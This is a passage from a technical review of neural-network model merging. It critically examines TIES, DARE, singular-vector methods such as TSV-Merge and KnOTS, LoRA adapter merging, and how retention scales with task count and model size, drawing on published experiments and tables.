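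TIES is also less sensitive to λ. Without validation data, the researchers set λ to 0.4 for task arithmetic and to 1 for TIES, which averages instead of adding. On ViT-B/32, TIES then scored 72.4% and task arithmetic 60.4%. Tuning λ alone raised task arithmetic to 70.1%, so most of that lead came from a poor choice of λ. On T5-base, task arithmetic scored higher with the fixed settings, at 73.2% against 69.7%. In another test on T5 models, which tried a range of λ values, both methods reached about 75% at best, but the lowest score was 68% for TIES and 55% for task arithmetic.

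To find out which steps matter, Yadav and colleagues removed one at a time and measured accuracy on validation data:

| Version | T5-base | T0-3B with (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Trimmed zeros included in the average | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Sign election, the step that motivates the method, added 1.4 and 1.1 points. Leaving the zeros out of the average added 1.9 and 3.2 points, and tuning λ added 2.5 and 5.2. The last two both control how large the merged changes are, so much of the benefit of TIES seems to come from keeping each expert's large changes near full strength, as with task C's change to weight 2 in the example.

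Another experiment tested whether signs matter within a single expert. The researchers reversed the signs of the largest 20 or 30% of an expert's weight changes, each with a set probability, and performance fell steadily as that probability rose. Reversing the signs of the smallest 70 or 80% had little effect.

This experiment shows that the direction of large changes matters, but it doesn't directly test what conflict does in a merge. Two equal and opposite changes cancel to zero, so they are deleted rather than reversed. TIES itself reverses the change of an expert that loses a sign election, as when task A's −3 became +5. The experiment is therefore as much evidence that sign election can do harm as evidence that it helps.

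A result in an appendix to the same paper counts against using sign conflict to measure how incompatible tasks are. For each of three tasks, Yadav and colleagues compared ten BERT models that different people had fine-tuned on that task. These models had about as many sign conflicts as models trained on different tasks. The researchers suspect that a large network has many subsets of weights that can do a task equally well, so separate training runs move the same weight in different directions.

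### What the signs of a jointly trained model show

The strongest evidence that signs matter is the test described earlier, in which Yadav and colleagues used signs from a jointly trained model in their eleven-task (IA)³ merge. This raised the score from 66.4 to 72.0, closing 84% of the 6.7-point gap between TIES and joint training, although the magnitudes still came entirely from the separate experts.

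That percentage is an upper bound on what conflict between experts can explain, because the signs carry a lot of information about the joint solution. Suppose that the joint model's changes t₁, …, tₙ follow a bell curve around zero. Replace every change with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The cosine similarity between this vector of signs and the original is

Σ|tᵢ| / (√n · ‖t‖) ≈ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Knowing only the sign of each weight's change in the joint solution, which takes one bit per weight, is therefore enough to get most of the way to that solution. The test shows that the experts' magnitudes are good enough once they have the right signs. It doesn't show that sign conflicts caused 84% of the loss, because the joint signs can also overrule experts that agree with one another.

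It also doesn't show that anyone can find those signs with little data. Yadav and colleagues tried to estimate them by joint training on only 32 examples per task. The merge scored 67.7 when this training started from the average of the experts and 66.5 when it started from scratch. The better attempt recovered 1.3 of the 6.7 points, about a fifth of the gap. The researchers ran both tests only with (IA)³, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so the 84% may not hold for other kinds of expert.

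### Do sign conflicts predict which merges fail?

Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation between sign conflicts and the loss from merging in their 28 pairs of language experts. If sign conflict were the main cause of failure, pairs with more conflicts should have lost more. They counted the weights that the two task vectors moved in opposite directions and compared this count with the loss under five merging methods. The p-values (the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance) ranged from 0.379 for TIES to 0.882 for DARE.

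With 28 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Counting sign conflicts also gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one, whereas TIES deals only with conflicts among large changes. Cao and colleagues also tried a measure that accounts for size. Its p-values were lower for four of the methods, between 0.156 and 0.235, but still not significant. The distance between hidden states did predict the loss on the same pairs, so the sample was large enough to reveal sign conflict as a strong predictor if it had been one.

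Lee and colleagues found that destructive merges tended to have less sign conflict than harmless ones. For each of their 22 merges, they calculated how much of the disagreement between experts came from opposing signs. They scored this measure by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. A measure no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The conflict measure had an AUC of 0.25, and a related measure of how poorly the experts' changes align had 0.08. Three measures based on the size of the updates had AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00.

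A merge can score higher than another even when a larger share of its disagreement comes from opposing signs. In a merge of a mathematics expert and a finance expert, only 3.6% of the disagreement came from opposing signs, yet the score on general tests fell from 68.1 to 37.0. In a merge of eight experts, the share was 72% and the score was 68.0.

The number of experts explains part of this reversal. Adding experts increases conflict, but it also shrinks each update, which protects large merges. All seven destructive merges were pairs, as were 11 of the 15 harmless ones. Among pairs alone, the published values give an AUC of 0.34, which isn't clearly different from 0.5 with so few merges. The results therefore show that conflict doesn't help predict which merges will fail, but not that it protects a merge.

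### A remedy can help without predicting failure

Neither study rules out a benefit from TIES. If most pairs of experts have sign conflicts on a similar share of their weights, those conflicts could lower every merge's score by a few points without explaining why some merges lose far more than others. In the mathematics and code merge, the two experts had opposite signs on about 42% of the weights, close to the 50% expected from random signs.

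That merge also offers a direct test of the remedy. Lee and colleagues multiplied the merged update by a coefficient c and measured the average on six general tests, where the base model scores 68.1:

| c | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 61.1 |
| 0.7 | 35.1 | 49.3 |
| 1.0 | 28.8 | 30.4 |

TIES did better than task arithmetic at every setting, by as much as 14 points. Performance still collapsed with TIES, but at a larger coefficient. At c = 1, neither method solved any school maths problems. At c = 0.5, TIES solved 65.8% of them and task arithmetic solved 23.0%, but both scored zero on a separate set of coding tests with a chat prompt.

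Part of the improvement comes from changing the model less. The TIES update was 80% as long as the plain average, so TIES at c = 0.5 moves the weights about as far as task arithmetic at c = 0.4. Interpolating in the table gives task arithmetic a score of roughly 56 at c = 0.4. By this rough estimate, about 7 of the 12 points that TIES gained at c = 0.5 come from the shorter update, and about 5 come from selecting which changes to keep.

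DARE made the same merge worse, and its extra length accounts for the damage. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.26, the value that Lee and colleagues measured, deleting 90% of the entries should make the average

√((20 + 0.52) / (2 + 0.52)) ≈ 2.85

times as long. They measured exactly 2.85. With this setting the merge scored 30.0, down from 49.5 for task arithmetic. Deleting 50% should lengthen the average by a factor of 1.34, and a plain average of that length would score about 37 by interpolation. DARE scored 39.2. Removing nearly all the sign conflicts did nothing to save a merge whose update was already too long.

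In the eight-task merges by Cao and colleagues, TIES had no overall advantage over task arithmetic. It lost less on four of the eight language models and more on the other four, and its average loss was 23.7%, compared with 21.6% for task arithmetic. TIES was 7.6 points better on T5-large but more than 9 points worse on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The gains from 2023 therefore don't carry over reliably to newer models and other tasks.

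### Merging public checkpoints

Most tests use experts that researchers trained for the purpose, each on a separate task. In practice, people often merge downloaded models that strangers fine-tuned for overlapping or conflicting goals. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on such models. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each base model, they merged random sets of 2 to 10 versions, then all 12, and measured accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks.

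These are the average changes from the base model, in percentage points, with the share of merges that beat the base model in brackets:

| Number merged | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 (49%) | +0.11 (78%) |
| 4 | +0.50 (88%) | +0.14 (85%) |
| 8 | +0.87 (100%) | +0.17 (85%) |
| 12 | +1.02 (100%) | +0.13 (75%) |

Task arithmetic improved as more models were added, and Hitit and colleagues conclude that it was the only method that reliably gave gains. One variant, with an extra step after the addition, did about as well with 12 models but often failed with fewer. For three of the four base models, the task-arithmetic merge of all 12 also beat the best single fine-tuned version. TIES scored close to the base model however many models were merged, and on Qwen3-8B its small gain became a small loss with 12 models.

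The settings explain some of this difference. Hitit and colleagues used λ = 1 for task arithmetic but λ = 0.1 for TIES, and kept only the largest 10% of each model's changes. An update that small can hardly improve or damage the model. When they varied the share of changes that TIES keeps, accuracy was highest at very low and very high shares and dropped in between. Keeping all the changes also gave good results, but they avoided that setting because it makes TIES nearly identical to task arithmetic. In this study, sign election produced no useful gains under settings mild enough to avoid damage.

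It also measures general ability rather than task capacity. The benchmarks don't test the special skill of each fine-tuned version, such as theorem proving or financial analysis, and only a quarter of the individual versions beat their base model on them. A merge could gain a point in general ability while losing most of what its 12 component models were trained to do. The rise in score as more models are merged resembles the held-out curves described earlier.

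### Does TIES raise the limit or slow the decline?

TIES can let someone who accepts a fixed loss, say 10%, merge a few more tasks, but it doesn't remove the limit. Its retention falls with every added task, though more slowly than that of task arithmetic in the 2023 tests. Its best results close only about a quarter of the gap to joint training, which keeps retention nearly flat as tasks are added for eight image tasks.

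TIES also becomes less effective as the number of tasks grows, because more experts contribute to each entry but only one sign is kept. Suppose again that each expert keeps a random 20% of its entries, with random signs and equal magnitudes, and that ties are broken at random. An expert then loses about 5% of its kept changes to the opposing sign in a merge of two, 24% in a merge of eleven and 41% in a merge of a hundred. Real experts share some signs, so their losses should be smaller, but the method does nothing to stop those losses from growing. The merges described here that used TIES or DARE on language models combined at most twelve experts, so the larger figures remain untested.

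The case for DARE is weaker. It shows that fine-tuned models can do without most of their individual weight changes, but this concerns storage rather than merging. Its expected update is the same as task arithmetic's, which gives no reason to expect that more tasks can be merged, and its longer updates make it riskier when the experts have moved far from the base model. Both methods also treat each weight separately, although interference in a layer depends on which input directions an update responds to, and a direction usually involves many weights.

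## Does keeping tasks in separate directions let more be merged?

TIES and DARE edit a task vector one weight at a time. Other methods split each layer's update into directions and try to stop different tasks' directions from overlapping. These methods work much better on image models, where the best-known one has higher retention with 20 tasks than task arithmetic has with 8.

### Task Singular Vectors

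*Singular value decomposition*, or SVD, rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along an input direction, v, multiplies the result by a strength, σ, and outputs it along an output direction, u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and the output directions are too. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first k add up to the best rank-k approximation of the matrix.

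Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, use SVD to merge T experts one layer at a time. Their method, TSV-Merge, has four steps:

1. Split each task's update for the layer into its parts.
2. Keep the strongest 1/T of each task's parts. With 8 tasks and a layer of width 768, that is 96 parts per task.
3. Collect the input directions of all the tasks and replace them with the nearest set of directions that are all perpendicular. Do the same for the output directions.
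4. Rebuild the update from the new directions and the old strengths, and add it to the base model.

Step 3 can accommodate a share of at most 1/T per task, because T tasks with d/T directions each use all d directions of the layer.

Suppose task 1's update responds to the input direction (1, 0) and task 2's to (0.6, 0.8). A task 1 input along (1, 0) triggers the first update at full strength and the second at 0.6. Turning both directions outwards by the same angle gives the nearest perpendicular pair, (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The same input now triggers the first update at 0.95 and the second at 0.32. If the updates are equally strong, interference falls from 36% of the signal's power to 11%. Some interference remains because the method changes only the updates, so the task 1 input still points along (1, 0).

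Gargiulo and colleagues tested the method on sets of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/32, with retention in brackets. The last two columns give the share of the experts' improvement over the base model that each merge kept:

| Tasks | Base model | Experts | Task arithmetic | TSV-Merge | Kept by task arithmetic | Kept by TSV-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.3 | 92.8 | 70.8 (76.6%) | 85.9 (92.3%) | 51% | 84% |
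| 14 | 57.2 | 90.9 | 65.3 (72.1%) | 80.1 (87.9%) | 24% | 68% |
| 20 | 56.1 | 91.4 | 60.5 (66.8%) | 77.1 (84.3%) | 13% | 59% |

On the larger ViT-L/14, retention under TSV-Merge still fell as tasks were added, from 97.0% to 94.4% and then 92.5%. Some of that drop may be due to which tasks were added rather than how many.

In the 2023 comparison by Yadav and colleagues, retention on eight tasks with ViT-B/32 was 81% for TIES and 98% for joint training. TSV-Merge's 92% closes about two thirds of that gap. The two teams used different experts, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the loss under TIES was evidently avoidable without further training.

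Neither half of the method achieves this alone. With 20 tasks, trimming the parts without separating them left retention at 66.3%, slightly below task arithmetic. Separating the directions without trimming raised it only to 69.9%. Separation without trimming can't work in a square layer, because each task's directions already fill the whole layer and step 3 just divides them all by √T. This happens on both the input and the output side, so the summed update is divided by T, which gives the plain average. The small gain presumably came from the network's rectangular layers, which have some spare dimensions on one side.

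The paper also defines a score for interference:

‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

U and V hold the output and input directions of all the tasks, and Σ holds their strengths. The entries of UᵀU and VᵀV are the cosines between pairs of directions. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each direction's cosine with itself and leaves the overlaps between different directions. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the resulting entries. Gargiulo and colleagues publish the scores only as graphs. At 8, 14 and 20 tasks, TSV-Merge had less interference and higher accuracy than task arithmetic.

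The score is lower by construction, because perpendicular directions make it zero. Only the accuracy is evidence that separation helps. The score can also be zero despite real interference, because two updates can have perpendicular output directions and still respond to the same input. For example, the earlier pair Δ₁ and Δ₂ would score zero, although both responded to (1, 0).

### How many tasks fit in a layer

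The paper's abstract reports compressing task vectors to 10% of their original size while keeping 99% of the accuracy. The 10% refers to storage, not rank. Storing k parts of a d by d matrix takes k input directions and k output directions, or about 2dk numbers, compared with d² for the full matrix, so 10% of the storage holds only 5% of the directions. The 20-task test used exactly 5% of the directions, and the trimmed experts, tested one at a time, kept 99.1% of their accuracy on ViT-B/32 and 99.7% on ViT-L/14.

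If each task needs 5% of a square layer's directions, 20 tasks fill the layer and a 21st must overlap with the others. Using fewer directions per task makes room for more tasks but lowers accuracy slightly more. ViT-B/32 lost 1.5 points of accuracy with 3% of the directions, which would allow 33 tasks, and ViT-L/14 lost 1.1 points with 2%, which would allow 50. Both models use a little over 20 directions per task at these settings, so the larger model fits more tasks mainly because its layers are wider. Related tasks could share directions, which would make room for more tasks.

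In practice, merging lowers retention well before the layers are full. With 20 tasks on ViT-B/32, trimming alone lowers retention by less than one point, but the full merge lowers it by almost 16. The other 15 points are lost from moving the directions apart and from inputs that still trigger other tasks' updates. With 8 tasks, trimming lowers retention by only 0.3 points and the full merge by almost 8.

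### Shared directions for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters tend to merge worse than fully fine-tuned experts. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because separately trained adapters extract unrelated features from the same input. The paper's method, KnOTS, joins all the tasks' updates for a layer side by side in one matrix and applies SVD. This gives one set of output directions shared by all the tasks, and a separate matrix for each task that maps its inputs to those directions. KnOTS then merges the task-specific matrices, usually with TIES, and rebuilds the layer.

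KnOTS therefore puts tasks in shared coordinates rather than separating them. This helps TIES find conflicts, because entries in the same position of two tables now concern the same output direction. The change of coordinates makes no difference to plain addition, because adding the tables and rebuilding the layer gives exactly the sum of the original updates.

KnOTS raised the retention of TIES from 63.7% to 68.0% on eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, and from 75.2% to 78.2% with ViT-L/14. On six Llama adapters for judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised retention from 90.0% to 92.9%.

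The 68.0% includes what the base model could already do without the adapters. *Compress then Merge* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the base model's scores on the same eight tasks, which work out to an average retention of 60.5%. TIES therefore kept about 8% of the eight adapters' improvement over the base model, and KnOTS with TIES kept about 19%.

*Scaling Laws in Model Merging* (Ecsedi, 2025), an undergraduate thesis by one of the KnOTS researchers, tested whether the advantage of KnOTS depends on the choice of tasks. Ecsedi evaluated all 247 possible merges of two or more tasks from a set of eight, on two sizes of CLIP. Methods with KnOTS did better at every number of tasks, and their lead grew as the number rose. The best scaling coefficients for task arithmetic and TIES shrank in larger merges, while KnOTS with TIES could keep higher ones. Because the tests covered every combination,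 the advantage can't be due to a lucky selection among these eight tasks, but the results don't cover merges that include a ninth task.

*PGSB* (2026) points out that KnOTS finds common directions only on the output side, and each task keeps its own input structure. This is a further limitation because whether one task's update disturbs another task depends on the input side.

### Sixteen adapters in one

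He and colleagues set themselves a harder goal, a merged update that is itself a LoRA adapter of the original rank. The sum of eight rank-16 updates can have rank 128, so most of its directions have to go. The usual procedure merges first and then keeps the 16 strongest parts, which favours whichever tasks had the largest updates. Compress then Merge chooses the directions first:

1. Rescale the updates so that their lengths are more alike.
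2. Find the 16 input and 16 output directions that together reproduce the rescaled updates best.
3. Write each original update as a 16 by 16 table in those directions.
4. Merge the tables with an ordinary method such as TIES.

With eight image adapters, the compressed merge reached a retention of 70.7%, compared with 66.3% for the best competing single adapter. The best merge without a rank limit reached 75.9%. On the six sentence-judging tasks, the compressed merge reached 95.6% and beat every merge without a rank limit. Those tasks are closely related, so a few shared directions may cover most of what they need.

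The researchers then doubled the number of image tasks to 16 and also scored the base model. The last column gives the share of the possible gain over the base model, counted in points of retention:

| Model | Retention on 16 tasks | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, nothing merged | 71.80 | 0% |
| Best competing single adapter | 72.45 | 2% |
| Compress then Merge | 73.08 | 5% |
| Best merge without the rank limit | 77.96 | 22% |

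The best competing adapter lost nearly all of its experts' skill and performed about the same as the unchanged base model. Its retention of 72% could be misread as a loss of only about a quarter of that skill.

Average retention can rise even when adding tasks makes the merged model worse at the earlier ones. For Compress then Merge, it rose from 70.7% with 8 tasks to 73.1% with 16, because the base model was already good at most of the new tasks. On the original eight tasks, retention fell from 70.7% to 62.4%, less than two points above the base model.

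The rank limit explains only part of this failure. A layer of width 768 has room for 48 separate rank-16 updates, so 16 adapters needn't overlap, yet the best merge without the limit still kept only 22% of the gain. He and colleagues argue that for very different tasks, any single adapter of fixed rank must lose information. That is true if the adapter has to reproduce the sixteen original updates, but one trained on all the tasks together wouldn't have to. The experiment doesn't include such an adapter, so limited storage may not have been the obstacle.

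### Separating tasks during training

A merging method has to work with whatever directions training happened to produce. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, change the training instead. They fine-tune the linearised model, in which a task vector τ changes the output for an input x by τ · ∇f(x), and add a penalty to each expert's loss:

loss on its own task + β · (sum over the other tasks of ‖τ · ∇f(x)‖²)

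Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and each x is an input from another task. The penalty is the squared change that the expert would cause on that input. When it reaches zero for every task, the linearised model has weight disentanglement. Calculating the penalty requires inputs from the other tasks but no labels. To save time, each training step covers only one of the other tasks, taking them in turn.

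On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, the penalty raised the accuracy of the merged linearised experts from 74.3% to 84.5%, and their retention from 85.0% to 97.6%. That retention is relative to linearised experts, which are somewhat weaker than ordinary ones. Relative to ordinary experts, it is 94%, compared with 98% for joint training. With the penalty, the scaling coefficient hardly mattered. A plain sum (λ = 1) scored 84.2%, compared with 19.9% for a plain sum of ordinary task vectors.

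This kind of separation could have far more room than separation within a layer. Leaving the output for one image exactly unchanged imposes one linear condition on τ for each number in the output. A task vector with 113 million entries could in principle satisfy about that many conditions, enough for some 220,000 images with 512 output numbers each. The limit would grow with the number of weights instead of the width of a layer, and similar images would use less of it because their conditions nearly coincide. But this count does not include the requirement that each expert learn its own task, and Yoshida and colleagues tested at most eight tasks.

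However, the experts can no longer be trained independently, because training each one requires sample inputs from the tasks it will be merged with. Those inputs are part of what joint training requires. Two of the experiments relaxed this requirement. In one, each expert was trained to avoid interfering only with earlier tasks in a sequence, and the merged model still scored 83.6%. The other started with two existing linearised experts that interfered badly, one for satellite images and one for house numbers, and 100 extra training steps with the penalty raised retention above 99%.

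Linearised models are also slower to run. The method in *Learning Not To Interfere*, described earlier, has the same aim and also works on language models.

### Keeping something for each task

The systems that retain the most accuracy store something extra for every task and use it when the task is known. Wang and colleagues' masks work this way. For T tasks, an alternative from Gargiulo and colleagues stores the strongest 1/T of each task's parts and adds only the relevant task's parts to the base model. Across three sizes of CLIP and up to 20 tasks, this kept 99.1 to 99.9% of the experts' accuracy.

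On ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, the same parts gave a retention of 99.1% when used one task at a time and 84.3% when TSV-Merge combined them. The information about each task was present in both cases, but the merged model has no way to switch off the other 19 tasks' parts.

The extra storage grows with the number of tasks. Suppose that the weights are 32-bit numbers and the layers are square. An uncompressed mask costs one bit per weight, or 1/32 of a model, and 5% of a task's directions cost 1/10 of a model. These are the totals, in multiples of the base model's size:

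| Contents | 8 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model and a rank-16 adapter per task (layers of width 4,096) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Base model, summed task vector and a mask per task | 2.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Base model and 5% of each task's directions | 1.8 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| All the experts | 8 | 20 | 100 |

Gargiulo and colleagues describe their storage as constant, at about twice the size of the original model, because each task's share shrinks to 1/T with T tasks. That share can't shrink indefinitely. With 100 tasks, ViT-B/32 would keep about 8 of 768 directions per task, and it already loses 1.5 points of accuracy with 23 tasks. Once each task needs a fixed number of directions, storage grows in proportion to T. The table also shows that, for experts that began as LoRA adapters, keeping every adapter can take less storage than compression.

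These systems use different weights for each task, so they are compressed collections of experts rather than single merged models. They show that many tasks can share a small amount of storage, but they need to be given a task label to select the right weights.

A *router* chooses the task from the input, so no label is needed. Crisostomi describes a router called MASS, which uses the directions from SVD to send each input through the parts of the network's updates that suit it. The network must still store every task's parts, and its accuracy depends on the router choosing the right ones.

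Picking the right label from all the tasks at once is hard even for experts that haven't been merged. Stoica and colleagues pooled the labels of their eight image tasks into one list of 748 and didn't reveal which task each image came from. They ran all eight unmerged experts on every image and took the most confident answer, which was right only 40.7% of the time. The experts average 84.1% when each is tested on its own task and labels. Some of the drop comes from near-duplicate labels, such as "islet" and "island", and the researchers attribute much of the rest to experts that were confidently wrong about unfamiliar images. The KnOTS merge did better, at 46.8%, with a single set of weights.

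*Task-vector bases* also reduce storage, but they do produce one merged model. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) sort T task vectors into m groups by cosine similarity, merge each group into one vector, and store only the merged vectors. Users can later combine these with new coefficients or add another task, which a finished merge doesn't easily allow.

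Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a merged model can be than each expert, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of tasks. But the theorem requires coefficients that add up to 1, as in averaging, and under the same assumptions the unmerged base model satisfies a bound at most half as large. The theorem is therefore not evidence that merging scales without limit.

Grouping also makes tasks harder to remove. To make a model forget one task, the method subtracts the vector of the most similar group, which may also weaken every other task in that group.

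## Do larger models hold more tasks?

If a network's size limits how many tasks it can combine, the limit should rise as the network grows. In the estimate for random directions, the number of tasks scales with the width of the layers, and so with roughly the square root of the number of weights. Testing this requires varying both the number of experts and the size of the model, which only a few research teams have done.

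### PaLM-2 from 1 to 64 billion weights

In 2024, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* tested PaLM-2, a family of Google language models from 2023, at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. At each size, it used two base models, the plain pre-trained model and an instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version was the plain model trained further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, with the test tasks removed from the collection.

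They fully fine-tuned every base model on eight kinds of task, including summarisation, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. Then they merged two, four, six or eight of the experts. Four merging methods and three random draws of tasks per setting made 384 merges. These are the retention figures for task arithmetic, in percent, with joint training on all eight tasks for comparison:

| Base model | Weights | 2 experts | 4 | 6 | 8 | Joint training |
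|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 billion | 66 | 52 | 44 | 39 | 87 |
| | 8 billion | 68 | 54 | 54 | 42 | 106 |
| | 24 billion | 72 | 56 | 60 | 46 | 120 |
| | 64 billion | 80 | 74 | 69 | 67 | 96 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 billion | 91 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 96 |
| | 8 billion | 95 | 86 | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| | 24 billion | 96 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 98 |
| | 64 billion | 100 | 91 | 90 | 93 | 99 |

(The paper's text gives the falls from 66% to 39% and from 91% to 86% as results for 8 billion weights, but its full tables list them under 1 billion.)

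Larger models generally kept more of the experts' performance after merging, whatever the number of experts. Storage capacity can't explain much of this on the instruction-tuned base, because even the smallest model kept 96% of the experts' performance on all eight tasks when trained on them jointly. Merging lost ten points more than joint training in the smallest model and six points more at 64 billion weights, so size seems to help with combining the tasks.

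Results on the plain base are less orderly. With eight experts, the gap between merging and joint training widened from 48 points at 1 billion weights to 74 at 24 billion, then shrank to 29 at 64 billion. Plain averaging of eight experts gave retention of 26%, 32%, 27% and 67% at the four sizes, so retention was almost the same at 24 billion weights as at 1 billion, then more than doubled at 64 billion. Most of the evidence for a size effect on this base therefore comes from the 64-billion-weight model. The figures above 100% also mean that joint training beat the separate experts, so some of those experts were probably poor, and retention compares the merge with a weak standard.

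On the instruction-tuned base, retention falls at first as more experts are merged, then holds steady or recovers, which the paper describes as stabilising. The choice of tasks may explain part of this pattern. There is only one set of eight experts, but the results for four experts average three random sets, which are the same at every model size. If those four-expert sets contain tasks that merge badly, retention would dip at four experts in every row, as it does.

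### Size compared with the quality of the base model

Instruction tuning made more difference than model size. With eight experts, increasing the plain base model from 1 to 64 billion weights raised retention by 28 points, while instruction-tuning the 1-billion-weight model raised it by 47. The instruction-tuned model with 1 billion weights beat the plain model with 64 billion for every number of experts. Increasing the instruction-tuned model from 1 to 64 billion weights added only seven points.

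The researchers suggest that instruction tuning improves weight disentanglement by separating tasks further within the weights. But an instruction-tuned model can also do more of each task before merging, and retention includes that ability. The published results omit the base models' own scores on the held-in tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 47 points comes from what the instruction-tuned models could already do.

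The image models described earlier allow this correction. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights, but ViT-B/16 divides each image into smaller patches and is more accurate before fine-tuning. In the eight-task merges by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, it also had higher retention:

| Model | Base accuracy | Retention | Share of the experts' improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
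| ViT-B/32 | 48.4 | 76.5% | 51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2 | 80.0% | 52% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4 | 88.8% | 66% |

The last column is approximate and comes from the published averages. Between the two small models, retention rose by 3.5 points, but the share of the improvement that the models kept hardly changed, so the better starting point explains nearly all of the rise. ViT-L/14, which has roughly three times as many weights, kept a larger share. Size, or something that comes with it, did more for these image models than raise their starting point.

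The choice of merging method mattered less in the largest PaLM-2 models. With eight experts on the instruction-tuned base, the four methods ranged from 83% to 86% at 1 billion weights and all reached 93% at 64 billion. The researchers explain that a large model has far more weights than the limited fine-tuning data requires, so handling conflicts carefully gains little. On the plain base, the methods still differed at 64 billion weights, where TIES kept 56% and the other three kept 67%.

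Merging also helped larger models more on held-out tasks. The merge of eight instruction-tuned experts beat its base model by 5% at 1 billion weights and by 9% at 64 billion. Joint training beat the same base models by 11% at 1 billion and 5% at 64 billion, so merging did better at the largest size.

### A scaling law for merging

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested masks for each task, proposed one for merging in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They measured 10,866 merged models, mostly built from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each size they trained nine experts, one each on algebra, analysis, geometry, discrete mathematics, number theory, code, chemistry, physics and biology.

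Their measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next word-piece of a text. For a model with N weights and k merged experts, the formula is

E[L] = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

E[L] is the loss averaged over many choices of k experts. L∞(N) is a floor that the loss approaches as k grows, A(N) sets how far the loss is above that floor when only a few experts are merged, and b is a small correction fitted to the data.

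The 1/k term follows from averaging. Treat the task vectors as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely they spread around the mean. The average of k of them is μ + ε, where ε is zero on average and has covariance Σ/k. Now expand the loss around the weights θ_base + μ, where it has slope g and curvature H:

L(θ_base + μ + ε) ≈ L(θ_base + μ) + g · ε + ½ εᵀHε

Averaged over many choices of experts, the middle term vanishes because ε is as likely to point one way as the other. The last term becomes ½ Tr(HΣ)/k, where Tr(HΣ) adds up curvature times spread over all directions. So

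L∞ = L(θ_base + μ) and A = ½ Tr(HΣ)

and b is zero. With a single weight, a curvature of 2 and a variance of 0.3 give A = 0.3. One expert then has an expected loss 0.3 above the floor, and an average of three has 0.1.

The formula implies that the first few experts bring most of the gain. With b = 0, the share of the improvement from one expert to nine that k experts achieve is

(1 − 1/k) / (1 − 1/9)

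which is 56% for two experts, 75% for three and exactly 90% for five. Wang and colleagues measured slightly less, with a median of over 85% at five experts and over 90% at six. The figure depends on the size of the pool. Reaching 90% of the improvement from one expert to a hundred would take ten experts, so the result doesn't mean that a model has room for only five or six.

### Why the law doesn't contain a limit

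The derivation makes no assumption about what the tasks are. If k experts are chosen at random from a fixed set of nine, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/k − 1/9, which is again a constant plus a multiple of 1/k. Any nine vectors would produce this curve if the loss were close to quadratic around their mean. We can therefore learn a good deal from the close fit about the shape of the loss, but very little about how many tasks the weights can hold.

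Wang and colleagues average the loss over all nine domains, even for a merge of two experts. Each added expert therefore covers a domain that was already in the evaluation, as in the main graph by Ilharco and colleagues in 2022. The curves for single domains, such as algebra, average over every choice of k experts. At k = 1, only one of the nine models in that average is the algebra expert, so the curve can fall as k grows even if merging erases that expert's skill at algebra.

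As the number of experts grows, the merged model approaches θ_base + μ, the base model plus the average update, which keeps mainly what the experts share. This applies to all four methods in the study because the researchers kept the total weight of the experts constant. Their version of task arithmetic multiplies the average update by 0.8, which is the same as adding up the updates of k experts with λ = 0.8/k. The law describes how quickly the merged model approaches this limit as experts are added.

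The shared part was probably large in this study. Five of the nine domains are branches of mathematics, and a single model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote all the solutions that the experts trained on, so even experts in different subjects learned its way of laying out a solution.

The formula also can't describe a merge that gets worse as experts are added, because A/(k + b) always falls as k rises. In one set of results, where the researchers applied TIES at full strength to the model with 3 billion weights, the loss didn't fall steadily, and they added a term to the formula to fit it.

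### The effect of size in the scaling law

Larger merged models have lower loss almost entirely because larger models predict text better, whether or not they are merged. With plain averaging, the loss of the nine-expert merge fell 42%, from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that larger models are easier to merge. But the average loss of a single expert fell 40% over the same range, from 0.816 to 0.493.

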